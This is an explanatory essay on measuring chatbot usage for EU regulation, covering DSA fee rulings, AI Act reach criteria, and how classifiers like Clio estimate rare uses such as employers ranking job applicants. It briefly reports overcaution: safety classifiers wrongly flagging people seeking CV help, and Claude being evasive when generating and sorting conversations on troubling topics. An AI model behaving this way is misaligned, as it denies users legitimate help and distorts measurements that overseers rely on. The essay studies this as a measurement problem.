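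TikTok still won on procedure. On 10 September 2025, the court annulled the fee decisions for TikTok and Meta because the Commission had put the method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal document. The method was so essential to the fee that it belonged in a *delegated act*, a form of secondary legislation that the Commission must discuss with national experts and that the European Parliament and the Council can object to. Neither company had to prove its true number of users, because the burden was on the Commission to justify its procedure. The Commission failed to show that the method was too detailed for a delegated act or that confidentiality required a different route.

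The companies did not get their money back immediately. The court kept the fee decisions in effect for up to twelve months after its judgments become final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *the General Court annuls the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025). In its March 2026 report, the Commission listed both judgments as under appeal and nine other fee cases as pending. Those nine cases concern fees for Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat, and later fees for Meta and TikTok.

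The judges did not decide whether the market-research data were accurate. *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025) describes inaccurate data as the companies' main complaint. Accuracy matters less for setting a fee than for assigning a tier. If an estimate is 20% too high for every service, each one's share of the total stays the same, but a service with 38 million users appears to have 45.6 million and crosses the threshold. The court also held that "active recipients" must have the same meaning for fees and for designation, so a common method designed for fees would probably have to be good enough for designation too.

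### Reach in the AI Act

The AI Act also refers to numbers of users, but gives them less weight. Models normally enter its systemic-risk tier through the presumption based on training compute. As the European Commission (2025) confirms in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, it can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII. Several of these criteria concern the model itself, such as its benchmark results and its level of autonomy. Two concern its reach, as the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya shows:

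- The Commission considers whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The act presumes that it does once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.
- The Commission also considers the number of registered end users, for which the act gives no threshold.

A model that passes 10,000 business users meets one criterion, and the Commission must still consider the others before designating it. The figure also measures availability more than use, since a business that registered but never sent a request would seem to count.

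The DSA's counts cannot simply fill this gap, because they cover services and the AI Act's tier applies to models. A service may offer several models, so OpenAI's figure of 185.6 million search users does not show how many people used each one. Röttger and colleagues propose monthly reports for each model, which would avoid this problem, and expect the threshold to be in the millions. They reject surveys partly because ordinary users often don't know which model they are using. They also reject public indicators such as downloads and search volume, which cannot show how many people in the EU used a particular model in a given month. But they leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to require the monthly reports.

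It is also unclear whether reach alone could justify a designation. Röttger and colleagues think that taking reach into account is legally feasible. Annex XIII refers to models with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" the high-impact capabilities in Article 51, and Recital 111 treats reach as an alternative to capability. Hacker and colleagues think the annex is still tied to the act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. On that reading, a model with mediocre capabilities and 100 million users would stay outside the tier. The definition supports that reading, but the words "or an impact" would add little if a model always needed advanced capabilities.

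As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not designated any model because of its reach. It may rarely need to, since many large language models, probably including the most popular ones, already exceed the compute threshold.

Designating models by reach might also impose the wrong duties. Röttger and colleagues, whose main worry is bias, examined the third draft of the code of practice, which sets out how providers of systemic-risk models can comply with the act. The draft singled out four risks, all from advanced capabilities, and treated discrimination and risks to democracy as secondary. The DSA is more consistent because it selects services by audience size and then requires them to address harms that grow with that audience.

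### What a count of users can show

A user count measures reach, which for some harms is most of what a regulator needs to know. A slanted answer about an election matters more in a service with 185 million users than in one with 185,000. The Commission could designate ChatGPT without having to establish how many people ask it about elections, and OpenAI must now assess the risk to elections itself.

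A user count is nearly useless for identifying high-risk uses such as hiring. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million users in the EU, of whom 1,000 are employers ranking applicants, while a specialised screening product has 300 users, all recruiters. A threshold of 45 million would cover the chatbot but not the screening product. Lowering it to 300 would cover both, but also a great many apps that have nothing to do with hiring.

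Counting the users of a single function comes closer to measuring what people do. OpenAI's figure shows that about 185.6 million people a month used ChatGPT to look something up, although not what they looked for. A provider could produce a similar figure for any task with its own button or mode. But people can carry out most high-risk uses of a general chatbot in the ordinary text box, where one person might rank the drivers they manage and another might ask for a recipe.

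## How conversations are turned into a use distribution

To find out what people type into the ordinary text box, a provider has to analyse the conversations themselves. Large chatbots handle too many for staff to read, so providers use language models to read them. Providers can work bottom-up, by grouping similar conversations and then working out what each group is about, or top-down, by writing a list of categories first and assigning every conversation to one of them.

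The best-documented bottom-up system is Clio, from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe each step and print most of the prompts. Anthropic still uses the system but renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to a note added to its original announcement, also titled *Clio* (2024).

### Clio, step by step

Suppose the manager of a haulage company pastes twelve drivers' applications into a chatbot, asks for a ranking, and then asks for a polite rejection letter to the bottom eight. Clio was built for Claude, but its steps would work on any chatbot's logs.

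The conversation first has to be drawn in a random sample. Tamkin and colleagues used two sampling methods. The first picks conversations directly, so each is equally likely to be chosen. The second picks individual model replies and then keeps one per conversation, which favours long conversations. If the manager's exchange takes two replies and a programmer's takes twenty, the programmer's is about ten times as likely to be sampled. The second method also gives Clio the conversation only up to the sampled reply, so the text it analyses might include the ranking but not the letters. For their main figures on how people use Claude, they sampled a million conversations directly.

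Clio then extracts attributes, called *facets*, from each conversation. Ordinary code can calculate some of them, such as the number of turns. For the rest, a small language model reads the conversation and answers a question about it. The question for the main figures was what task the user wanted done. The answer could be at most two sentences long and had to leave out names and other proper nouns, for privacy. The manager's conversation might become "The task is to rank applicants for a driving job and write rejection letters." The later steps use this sentence instead of the conversation, even though it would be the same if a trainer had invented all twelve drivers for a course.

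An embedding model next turns the sentence into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The *k-means* algorithm then sorts the vectors into k groups. It starts with k centre points and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Each round reduces the sum of ‖x_i − μ_c(i)‖² over all conversations, where x_i is the vector for conversation i and μ_c(i) is the centre of its group.

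The analyst chooses k, the number of groups, which can run to many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues keep their exact values secret because people could use them to work out how much coordinated abuse could go on without forming its own group. A rare but lawful use can also fail to form its own group. Their cost estimate assumes groups of 100 conversations. If rankings make up 0.05% of a chatbot's conversations, as in the earlier example, a sample of 100,000 contains about 50 of them, or half a typical group. K-means could easily group them with conversations in which people improve their own CVs, since the summaries of both kinds mention jobs and applications.

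A larger model then names each group. It reads 50 random summaries from the group and, for contrast, the 50 closest summaries outside it. It writes a short description and a name of up to ten words, which has to fit most of the group. If job-seekers outnumber recruiters, the name might be "Improve CVs and job applications", and the manager's ranking would be counted under it. Clio also drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, to protect privacy.

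Finally, Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy. A model looks at batches of about 40 related groups, proposes broader categories and removes duplicates. It then assigns each group to the one category that fits best, even if several would do, and renames the categories to suit their contents. Clio repeats this until it has the desired number of categories at the top. The number of groups shrinks by a constant factor from one level to the next:

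n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

Here n_l is the number of groups at level l, and L is the number of levels. With three levels, 1,000 groups at the bottom and 10 at the top, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has 100 groups.

The shares of these categories make up the use distribution. In the published results for October 2024, web and mobile app development had the largest share, at over 10%. Business strategy and operations, which Anthropic describes as including professional emails and business data analysis, had nearly 6%. The manager's conversation could plausibly have been counted there, but readers couldn't tell from the published figure that it was about choosing drivers.

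### How accurate the groups are

Nobody knows the true mix of topics in real conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial ones. They chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning and investment, and used Claude to generate narrower topics within each, then 19,476 conversations about those topics in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped the conversations without being given the categories, and then assigned each group to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy varied little by language, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

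On a second artificial set, covering 18 troubling topics such as illegal drug manufacture, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think this is partly because some categories overlapped and partly because Claude was evasive about these topics when writing the conversations and when sorting them.

They also checked real conversations by hand and found that the summaries were accurate for 93% of a random sample of 100. The usual error was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation, so the manager's summary might mention only the rejection letters. On average, 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

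The 94% is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations into broad topics, but much weaker evidence that it could measure a high-risk use. The average category in the test contained nearly 1,000 conversations, while a use with a share of 0.05% would have had about ten. Claude models also wrote the test conversations that Claude models then sorted, and these are probably tidier than what a hurried manager types. Each test conversation came from a single topic, whereas roughly 10% of conversations on Anthropic's consumer chatbot span several, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). Clio puts each of these in only one group.

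The test also covered only what conversations were about. The appendix warns against citing its accuracy figures for other kinds of questions, such as how a user feels. The test did not cover whether a user is a recruiter or an applicant, either.

Anthropic now advises against using Clio's groups to measure prevalence. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so a difference in group size may be due to chance. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended groups to find out what each category contains.

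Both methods are fairly cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio can process 100,000 conversations for $48.81 at 2024 prices, of which $45 pays for the first reading. At that rate, the invented chatbot's provider could analyse its 10 million monthly conversations for about $4,900.

### OpenAI's fixed categories

OpenAI took the top-down approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), written with the Harvard economist David Deming. The study classified a representative sample of conversations on consumer accounts. A news summary, *What ChatGPT Users Want*, puts the sample at 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts it at 1.5 million conversations. The first figure is probably more precise, because the study classified individual messages.

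A language model labelled each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no researcher read the messages. The model assigned each message one of 24 topics, which the researchers then combined into broader ones. With separate prompts, it also labelled whether the message was part of someone's work, and whether the user was *asking* for information or advice, *doing* a task that produces some output, or *expressing* something without either aim.

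| How the study sorted messages | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| By topic | Practical guidance 28.3%, writing 28.1%, seeking information 21.3%, everything else 22.3% |
| By type of request | Asking 49%, doing 40%, expressing 11% |
| By connection with work | Not work about 70%, work about 30% |

The non-work share had risen from 53% about a year earlier. The manager's request for a ranking would count as work, and probably as "doing". Its topic is harder to predict, but it might be "practical guidance". The request for rejection letters would count as "writing". The message the researchers sampled would determine which of these labels entered the figures.

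Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post, quotes the prompt for identifying work, which gives "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a message that is likely part of work. The blogger tried the prompt on an invented work conversation that ended with a casual remark, and the model labelled it as non-work. That label may fit the remark, but it would be wrong for the conversation. If the law were to count rankings, the conversation would be the better unit, because a manager might rank twelve drivers and then end by typing "thanks".

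The same post reports that the researchers validated their classifiers on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and that the human labellers agreed only moderately about topics. Their agreement was κ = 0.46. The statistic κ (kappa) corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If labellers would agree 20% of the time by chance, a κ of 0.46 means they agreed about 57% of the time.

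This figure compares people with one another, so it does not show how often the classifier was right. It suggests that the right answer is poorly defined for these topics, since a model cannot match several people who disagree. People might agree more easily on a yes-or-no question about ranking job applicants. But if 0.05% of conversations involved such ranking, a random sample of 149 would probably contain none, so a regulator would need a validation set deliberately filled with rankings and near misses.

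Fixed categories allow comparisons between months and, if companies use the same classifier prompt, between companies, but they cannot reveal a use that nobody thought to list. If landlords began asking chatbots to choose between tenants, OpenAI's classifier would file their messages under existing topics, whereas Clio might form a new group and name it. Clio's method therefore suits the Commission's task of deciding which uses to add to the high-risk list, while OpenAI's suits counting uses already on the list.

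### Regular releases

Both companies now publish usage figures regularly. The first release of OpenAI's series, Signals, covered 100,000 de-identified conversations and showed a steady decline in work-related use of consumer ChatGPT from July 2024 to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). The series now extends to September 2026, and OpenAI still reports broad topics, work use and types of request. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI listed health-related documentation among the fastest-growing workplace tasks. That category could include anything from a doctor's referral letter to a gym's accident form, so its growth does not necessarily mean more use in a regulated field.

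Anthropic started its Economic Index in February 2025 with about a million conversations from a single week and kept only those about work (Axios, *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025). By June 2026, it was sampling some conversations every day (Anthropic, 2026). Daily sampling would suit a legal threshold better, because a single week might fall in a busy hiring season.

The published result closest to a legal category comes from outside researchers. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) ran that spring, three research groups wrote their own questions, and Claude answered them for roughly 250,000 conversations per group. A Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated "consequential" tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The AI Act's high-risk list is much narrower than this category, which surely includes ranking job applicants but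 also includes sending a customer the wrong invoice.

### From topics to legal categories

Published categories mostly describe the kind of help a user wants, whereas the AI Act's categories depend on who is being judged and what for. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, offer a vocabulary for this difference. A *use case* is a broad domain, such as hiring and promotion. A *use* is a specific problem within it, such as analysing videos of applicants' interviews. The *context* includes who interacts with the model, who will use the output and what the output will feed into. They distinguish these from the *task*, the technique the model applies, such as summarising a document. Summarising a film review for oneself may carry little risk, while summarising a legal contract may carry a lot, although the task is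 the same.

"Writing" is close to a task in this sense, and "business strategy" is a broad domain that the act does not regulate as such. Each of the published categories below could include conversations that the act treats differently.

| Published category | An employer assessing applicants | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A manager asks for a written assessment of each driver | A driver asks for a covering letter |
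| Practical guidance | A manager asks which three drivers to interview | A driver asks how to prepare for an interview |
| Business strategy and operations | A manager asks for a scoring table of applicants | A manager asks for a table of fuel costs |

More detailed topics would help only partly. A "recruitment" category would exclude the fuel costs, but it could still mix managers with drivers, and no calculation from the published shares can separate them. If writing makes up 28.1% of messages, anywhere from none to all of those messages could involve an employer assessing applicants.

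To measure the share of conversations that meet a legal definition, a provider has to go back to the conversations and check them against that definition. Clio has a suitable tool, a *screener* that processes a whole conversation and returns yes or no. Anthropic used it before the 2024 American elections to find conversations related to US politics or voting. The screener can use details that the privacy-protecting summaries leave out, such as whether the applications contain names.

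### A question about ranking applicants

A classification question for this use might read:

> Is the user asking for job applicants to be scored, ranked, filtered or compared, to help an employer or recruiter choose between them? Answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot tell". Answer "No" if the user is an applicant seeking help with their own application, or if the applicants are invented.

The model needs three facts to answer this, and a conversation may not contain any of them.

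| Fact needed | What could settle it | What would leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Who the user is | "We need two drivers by Monday" | A CV and a job advert, with "How good a match is this?" |
| Whether the applicants are real people | Complete applications with addresses and references | Short profiles that could come from a training course |
| Whether the output affects a decision | "I'll interview your top four" | A request for a ranking, and no further message |

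Automated classifiers can misjudge what a user is trying to do. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's own safety classifiers often flagged people who only wanted advice on their CVs. They suspect that the classifiers reacted to the kind of personal information that also appears when someone is trying to track or target another person.

The third fact is the hardest to establish, because the manager may follow the ranking, ignore it, or have chosen the drivers already and want a second opinion. Clio can analyse only what people type, not what they do with the output. The draft question is therefore about the ranking's apparent purpose, not its effect. That is fairly close to the AI Act, which also classifies by purpose. But a legislator who wanted to count only rankings that had influenced who got an interview would need more than conversation logs.

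A model that has to give a definite answer will give one even with almost no evidence, so Anthropic recommends including an option such as "Cannot tell". The option also shows how uncertain the result is. Suppose that, in a sample of 100,000 conversations, the model answers "Yes" for 30 and "Cannot tell" for 60. Even if it has made no mistakes, the true share could be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.09%. A legal threshold of 0.05% would fall inside that range, so the law would have to specify how to treat the "Cannot tell" answers.

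Small changes in a question's wording can also move conversations from one answer to another. In the 2026 pilot, the outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic says such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations, so its own staff revise their questions over several weeks. A regulator could do the same before finalizing the wording, but a provider that revised the question on its own would also be changing its own measured share.

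Users could supply some of the missing facts. Anthropic's June 2026 report links survey answers to usage data through its privacy-protecting system. A provider could similarly ask a sample of the users behind the "Yes" and "Cannot tell" answers whether they were hiring and whether they had used the ranking. The haulage company's manager might be less willing to answer after learning that a "yes" could make the company the provider of a high-risk system.

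## How errors distort the measured share of rare uses

Suppose a provider has settled the wording of the question about ranking applicants, and a classifier has answered it for a large sample of conversations. Some of the answers will be wrong, and two numbers describe how often. *Sensitivity* is the share of conversations that do rank applicants that the classifier flags, and *specificity* is the share of all other conversations that it does not flag.

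An overall accuracy figure, like Clio's 94% on broad topics, combines false positives and false negatives and can be very misleading about a rare use. If 0.5% of conversations are rankings, a classifier that always answers "No" is right 99.5% of the time but misses every ranking.

### How false alarms swamp a rare use

If p is the true share of rankings and q is the share that the classifier flags, then

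q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term is the rankings it catches, and the second is the other conversations it flags by mistake. As an illustration, take 100,000 conversations with a true share of 0.5%, a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 99%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 470 | 30 | 500 |
| Other conversations | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
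| Total | 1,465 | 98,535 | 100,000 |

The classifier labels about 99% of these conversations correctly, but the measured share is 1.47%, almost three times the true share. Only about a third of the flagged conversations are rankings. Many of the others would probably be near misses, such as a driver asking how well a CV fits a job advert.

The distortion gets worse as the use gets rarer. In the running example, employers rank applicants in 0.05% of the chatbot's conversations, but this classifier would report 1.05%. If another chatbot's true share were ten times as large, at 0.5%, its measured share would be only 1.4 times as large.

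Online platforms have the same problem when they measure harmful content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. They calculate that if the true share is 0.1%, wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless views makes about half of all flags false. Missed cases distort the measured share less, since a classifier that catches 90% of real cases can lower it by only a tenth. The team therefore writes the classifier's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms, as long as it still catches enough real cases.

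### Correcting the measured share

Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the formula for the true share:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that label text, and estimates their sensitivity and specificity from a separate human-labelled sample. In the illustration, the correction gives 0.00465 / 0.93, or exactly 0.5%.

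That correction works because the illustration assumes a specificity of exactly 99%. Suppose the provider knows only that it lies between 98.5% and 99.5%. At 98.5%, false alarms alone would account for about 1.5% of conversations, slightly more than the classifier flagged, so the formula gives a small negative number, which in practice means zero. At 99.5%, the corrected share is about 1.03%. If the law set its threshold at 0.5%, nobody could apply it, because the same records would fit both a chatbot that nobody uses for hiring and one with twice the permitted share.

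Even a range of one percentage point takes about 1,500 human-labelled conversations without a ranking, and many validation sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, tested its classifier on 94 pairs of comments that were not similar. The classifier got 91 right, which is compatible with a specificity anywhere from about 91% to 99%. That range could be narrow enough for measuring a common use, but it would be far too wide for one with a share of 0.5%.

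The correction is even more fragile when the classifier is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable when the formula's denominator is small. If sensitivity fell from 94% to 60%, the denominator would fall from 0.93 to 0.59, and each error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity would shift the corrected share by about 0.17 points instead of 0.11.

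### About five conversations in 250,000

Even a perfect classifier would leave sampling error, because the provider labels only some of its conversations. For example, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives shares for a common, an uncommon and a very rare subject, all from the same 250,000 conversations. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) describes these as a random sample of American conversations on Claude's consumer app from 21 to 27 September. The last two columns below can be calculated from the shares and the sample size.

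| Kind of conversation | Reported share | Conversations in the sample | 95% interval from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | about 14,375 | 5.66% to 5.84% |
| About elections or voting | 0.51% | about 1,275 | 0.48% to 0.54% |
| Breaks Anthropic's election rules | about 0.002% | about 5 | 0.0006% to 0.005% |

The first two percentages are shares of all American conversations on the app. The third, 0.002%, must be as well, because even a single conversation would be 0.007% of the political conversations or 0.08% of those about elections. If all five rule-breaking conversations were about elections, a company could truthfully report them as 0.002% of all American conversations or as 0.4% of those about elections.

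The count of five is uncertain. EconoTimes reports that another of Anthropic's figures, 0.01% for requests for voting recommendations, is the upper end of a 95% interval. If the 0.002% is also an upper end, the sample contained perhaps one rule-breaking conversation, or none. If it is the estimate itself, the interval runs from fewer than 2 conversations to nearly 12. A regulator could safely conclude that such requests are very rare, but could not tell whether they had doubled since the last report.

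False alarms can only add to the measured share, so they aren't a serious problem when a classifier flags only 5 conversations in 250,000. Their rate can hardly be much above 0.002%. But the classifier could still be missing most of the real cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions, and concludes that a rate near zero from such a judge is almost no evidence of the true rate. If Claude caught one in five rule-breaking requests, the 5 it flagged would mean the sample contained about 25. People who break rules also have some reason to word their requests innocently, which would make them harder to catch.

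### Conversations, users, tokens or applicants

The share of rankings also depends on the unit the provider counts. Suppose 2 million people use the invented chatbot in a month, and 500 of them make all 5,000 rankings. An average conversation has 2,000 *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, but a ranking has 40,000 because the manager pastes in whole applications. Each ranking covers 12 applicants.

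| Unit | Rankings | All activity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,000 | 10 million | 0.05% |
| Users | 500 | 2 million | 0.025% |
| Tokens | 200 million | about 20 billion | about 1% |
| People affected | up to 60,000 applicants | no obvious total | none |

A legal threshold of 0.5% would cover this chatbot if the share were measured in tokens, but the chatbot would fall far below it if the share were measured in conversations or users. Tokens are probably the worst measure for hiring, because the share would fall if managers pasted in shorter CVs. The number of applicants is the closest measure of potential harm, but a provider could only estimate it, since the same person may apply to several firms. There is also no natural total to divide it by, so a legislator who cared about applicants might do better to set the threshold as an absolute number.

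In their work on Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues count views instead of posts, because a post may reach a huge audience or nobody. They also describe *user reach*, the share of each day's users who saw at least one violating post, but leave a full treatment to future work because it requires combining records for each user.

Counting users rather than conversations also multiplies false alarms. Suppose a provider counts anyone with at least one flagged conversation in a month as an employer ranking applicants. At a specificity of 99%, a person who has 50 unrelated conversations has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. Raising specificity to 99.9% cuts that to about 5%, which is still at least a hundred times the share of users who really rank applicants. The error rates therefore have to be measured for the same unit as the share. *Catching One in Five*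 had a sensitivity for whole patterns of defects but a measured share for individual turns of conversation, so it treats its corrected figures as rough illustrations.

### Shares that change over time

A correct figure can go out of date within weeks. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app were about elections or voting by Election Day, 3 November, about ten times the share in late September. The broader political share rose by a much smaller factor, from 5.75% to about 10%.

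Ordinary deadlines also affect the measured share. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's public data, reports that the share of conversations about taxes fell from 0.34% in April 2026 to 0.14% in May. A legal threshold of 0.2% would have put Claude in a tax-advice tier in April but not in May. Hiring is also seasonal, though probably less so.

Averaging over a longer period would help, and the DSA already averages its user counts over six months. This seems sensible for hiring, but it could hide a surge in election use during the weeks that matter. If election use were 0.5% for 25 weeks and 5% for one week, the six-month average would be under 0.7%.

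A share can also fall because other uses grow. If the chatbot's traffic doubled to 20 million conversations and employers still ranked applicants in 5,000 of them, the share would halve to 0.025%, although just as many applicants would be affected.

Changes in definition are easy to mistake for changes in use. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* puts politics at about 0.5% of American conversations in April and May, against the 5.75% that Anthropic reported for September. Some of the rise may be real, since the election was closer. But when eight states held primaries in May, the average political share in those states rose only from about 0.4% to 0.5%. Most of the gap probably comes from how conversations were categorized, since the spring data give each conversation one main topic, while the September analysis includes any conversation that touches on politics, policy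 or social issues. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) puts election activity at just over 1% of use before that year's presidential vote, but that figure isn't comparable either, because it also includes business traffic through the API.

Updates to the classifier can also change the measured share. If an update lowers specificity from 99% to 98.9%, the measured share rises by 0.1 percentage points, which is twice the true share of rankings in the running example. Dobi and colleagues found that sensitivity differed by at least ten percentage points between individual models on Pinterest's content. They keep the same model version where they can, test every update against human labels, and periodically relabel old samples so that measurements stay comparable over time.

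A classifier's specificity can fall when the mix of conversations changes, even if the classifier itself does not. Suppose a classifier meant to detect employers ranking people wrongly flags 10% of conversations in which job-seekers polish their CVs, and makes no other false alarms. If those conversations are 2% of traffic in autumn, they add 0.2 percentage points to the measured share. If they rise to 4% in January, they add 0.4 points. An authority that corrected the January figure using the autumn specificity would wrongly conclude that employers had started ranking more people.

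### When Claude labels Claude's conversations

Anthropic's labelling model is also Claude, so it may misunderstand a request in the same way the chatbot did. Suppose the haulage company's manager types a brief request above twelve CVs, and the chatbot thinks he wants them edited and returns improved versions. The labelling model may make the same mistake, and the chatbot's answer in the transcript will support that reading. Running the classifier again, or having a related model check it, would then increase agreement between the labels without making them more accurate.

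It is unclear how large this effect is in usage data. But Anthropic warns its research partners about a consistent slant in Claude's descriptions of groups of conversations. The descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems. Part of the slant comes from the prompt, which slightly favours groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic could rewrite the prompt, but that may not remove the rest of the slant, which comes from Claude's own behaviour.

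Shared errors need not distort a trend within one company if they stay constant. They matter more when a law relies on comparisons between companies. If two chatbots have the same true share of rankings, 0.05%, but the first provider's classifier has a specificity of 99% and the second's 99.8%, the first will report about 1.05% and the second about 0.25%, which would put the provider with the worse classifier in the higher tier.

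A regulator could avoid this by giving every provider the same classifier, but might still have to measure the classifier's errors separately for each provider. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that one set of human labels can serve for several models only if the classifier makes the same errors on all of them. That seems doubtful for chatbots with different users, because a chatbot popular with students will have many more job-seekers improving their CVs than one that companies buy for their offices.

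Combining several models' votes is another partial remedy. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three language-model labels missed fewer cases and raised fewer false alarms than a typical single model, and did nearly as well as a single human reviewer. Voting would help less if all three models misread a case in the same way, so human labels are still needed as a check.

### What would make a figure usable

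A regulator cannot judge whether a measurement is precise enough without a threshold to compare it with. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that no major AI framework, including the EU's, defines acceptable risk as a number. They propose that an authority first set a maximum probability of failure, and that engineers then test whether a system stays below it. Their method measures how often a system fails, not what people use it for, but it makes sense to set the threshold first here too. The authority would have to define the use, the unit, the period and the threshold before anyone took measurements.

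A tier rule based on usage share would also have to specify what happens when the uncertainty interval around the measured share includes the threshold. If a system enters the tier only when the whole interval is above the threshold, a provider benefits from measuring badly, because a wide interval keeps its system out. If a system stays out only when the whole interval is below the threshold, the provider has a reason to pay for better measurement. The second rule resembles the Zalando judgment, in which the company's inability to separate its users counted against it.

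Each legal category needs its own human-labelled sample, because a classifier's error rates for ranking applicants are a poor guide to its error rates for assessing credit. Random sampling requires a lot of labelling. In the illustration with a true share of 0.5%, people would have to label about 38,000 conversations that don't involve ranking applicants to estimate a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 percentage points. The corrected share would then lie between about 0.39% and 0.61%, leaving aside other errors.

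Checking the flagged conversations directly takes fewer labels. Suppose people read 1,000 of the 1,465 flagged conversations and find that about 32% are rankings, then read 10,000 of the unflagged ones and find 3 that the classifier missed. Weighting the two groups by size gives a total of about 0.5%, with a range of roughly 0.43% to 0.60%, from fewer than a third as many labels. Pinterest similarly samples more of the content that another model rates as risky, then gives each such item less weight in the total so that the estimate stays unbiased. This made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the samples. Favoring risky content too strongly makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted items then dominate it. In a simulation, the most aggressive setting made the interval almost three times as wide as a moderate one.

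People would still have to read thousands of private conversations, and they would sometimes disagree. Pinterest checks its classifier against the majority vote of three human reviewers, and Dobi and colleagues found that such a majority differs measurably from a single review.

The provider should also publish the error rates and the interval, with enough detail for others to repeat the calculation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this well. It gives the counts behind its sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94), and calculates its intervals by resampling the data 10,000 times while varying both error rates. It also acknowledges the untested assumption that error rates measured on comparisons involving AI reviews hold for comparisons between human reviews. Pinterest, by contrast, keeps its absolute shares and the quality of its models for each policy confidential,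 so an authority could not use such figures to assign a tier.

A provider can show that a system is below the line without knowing the specificity. False alarms can only raise the measured share, so the true share can't exceed the measured share divided by the sensitivity. If the invented chatbot's provider measured 0.25% with a sensitivity of 94%, the true share would be at most about 0.27%, apart from sampling error, which is below a line at 0.5%. But the provider would first need enough real rankings to test the sensitivity. If the true share were 0.05%, it would have to read about 200,000 randomly sampled conversations to find 100 rankings.

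## Which usage the data leaves out

Even a perfect classifier can label only the conversations it receives. Most published figures on chatbot use come from consumer accounts. But organisations do most of the applicant screening, credit assessment and other activities on the AI Act's high-risk list, and they often use business subscriptions, products built on an API, or models running on their own servers.

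### One hiring tool, five sets of records

Suppose a recruiter at the haulage company uses the software firm's applicant-screening product instead of the public chatbot. The recruiter uploads twelve drivers' applications and clicks "Compare". The product sends the model each application in a separate request for a score out of 100. The product's own code then ranks the applications by score, and the recruiter interviews the top four drivers.

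The model itself never ranks anyone, and its provider may not be able to tell that the twelve requests belong together. In its January report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) explains that it can analyse its API traffic only as isolated pairs of a request and a reply, because requests arrive with no metadata linking them to earlier ones.

| Party | What it can know about the twelve drivers | What it usually cannot know |
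|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The twelve requests and the software firm's account, if the firm buys directly | Which employer is hiring, and that the scores form one ranking |
| Cloud company reselling the model | The same, if the firm buys through it and allows it to keep the text | The same |
| Software firm | The applications, the scores, the ranked list and the customer's name | Whether the recruiter followed the list |
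| Employer | Who got an interview, who got the job and why | How other employers use the product |
| Regulator | The software firm's documents and any complaints | Usage records that it has not requested |

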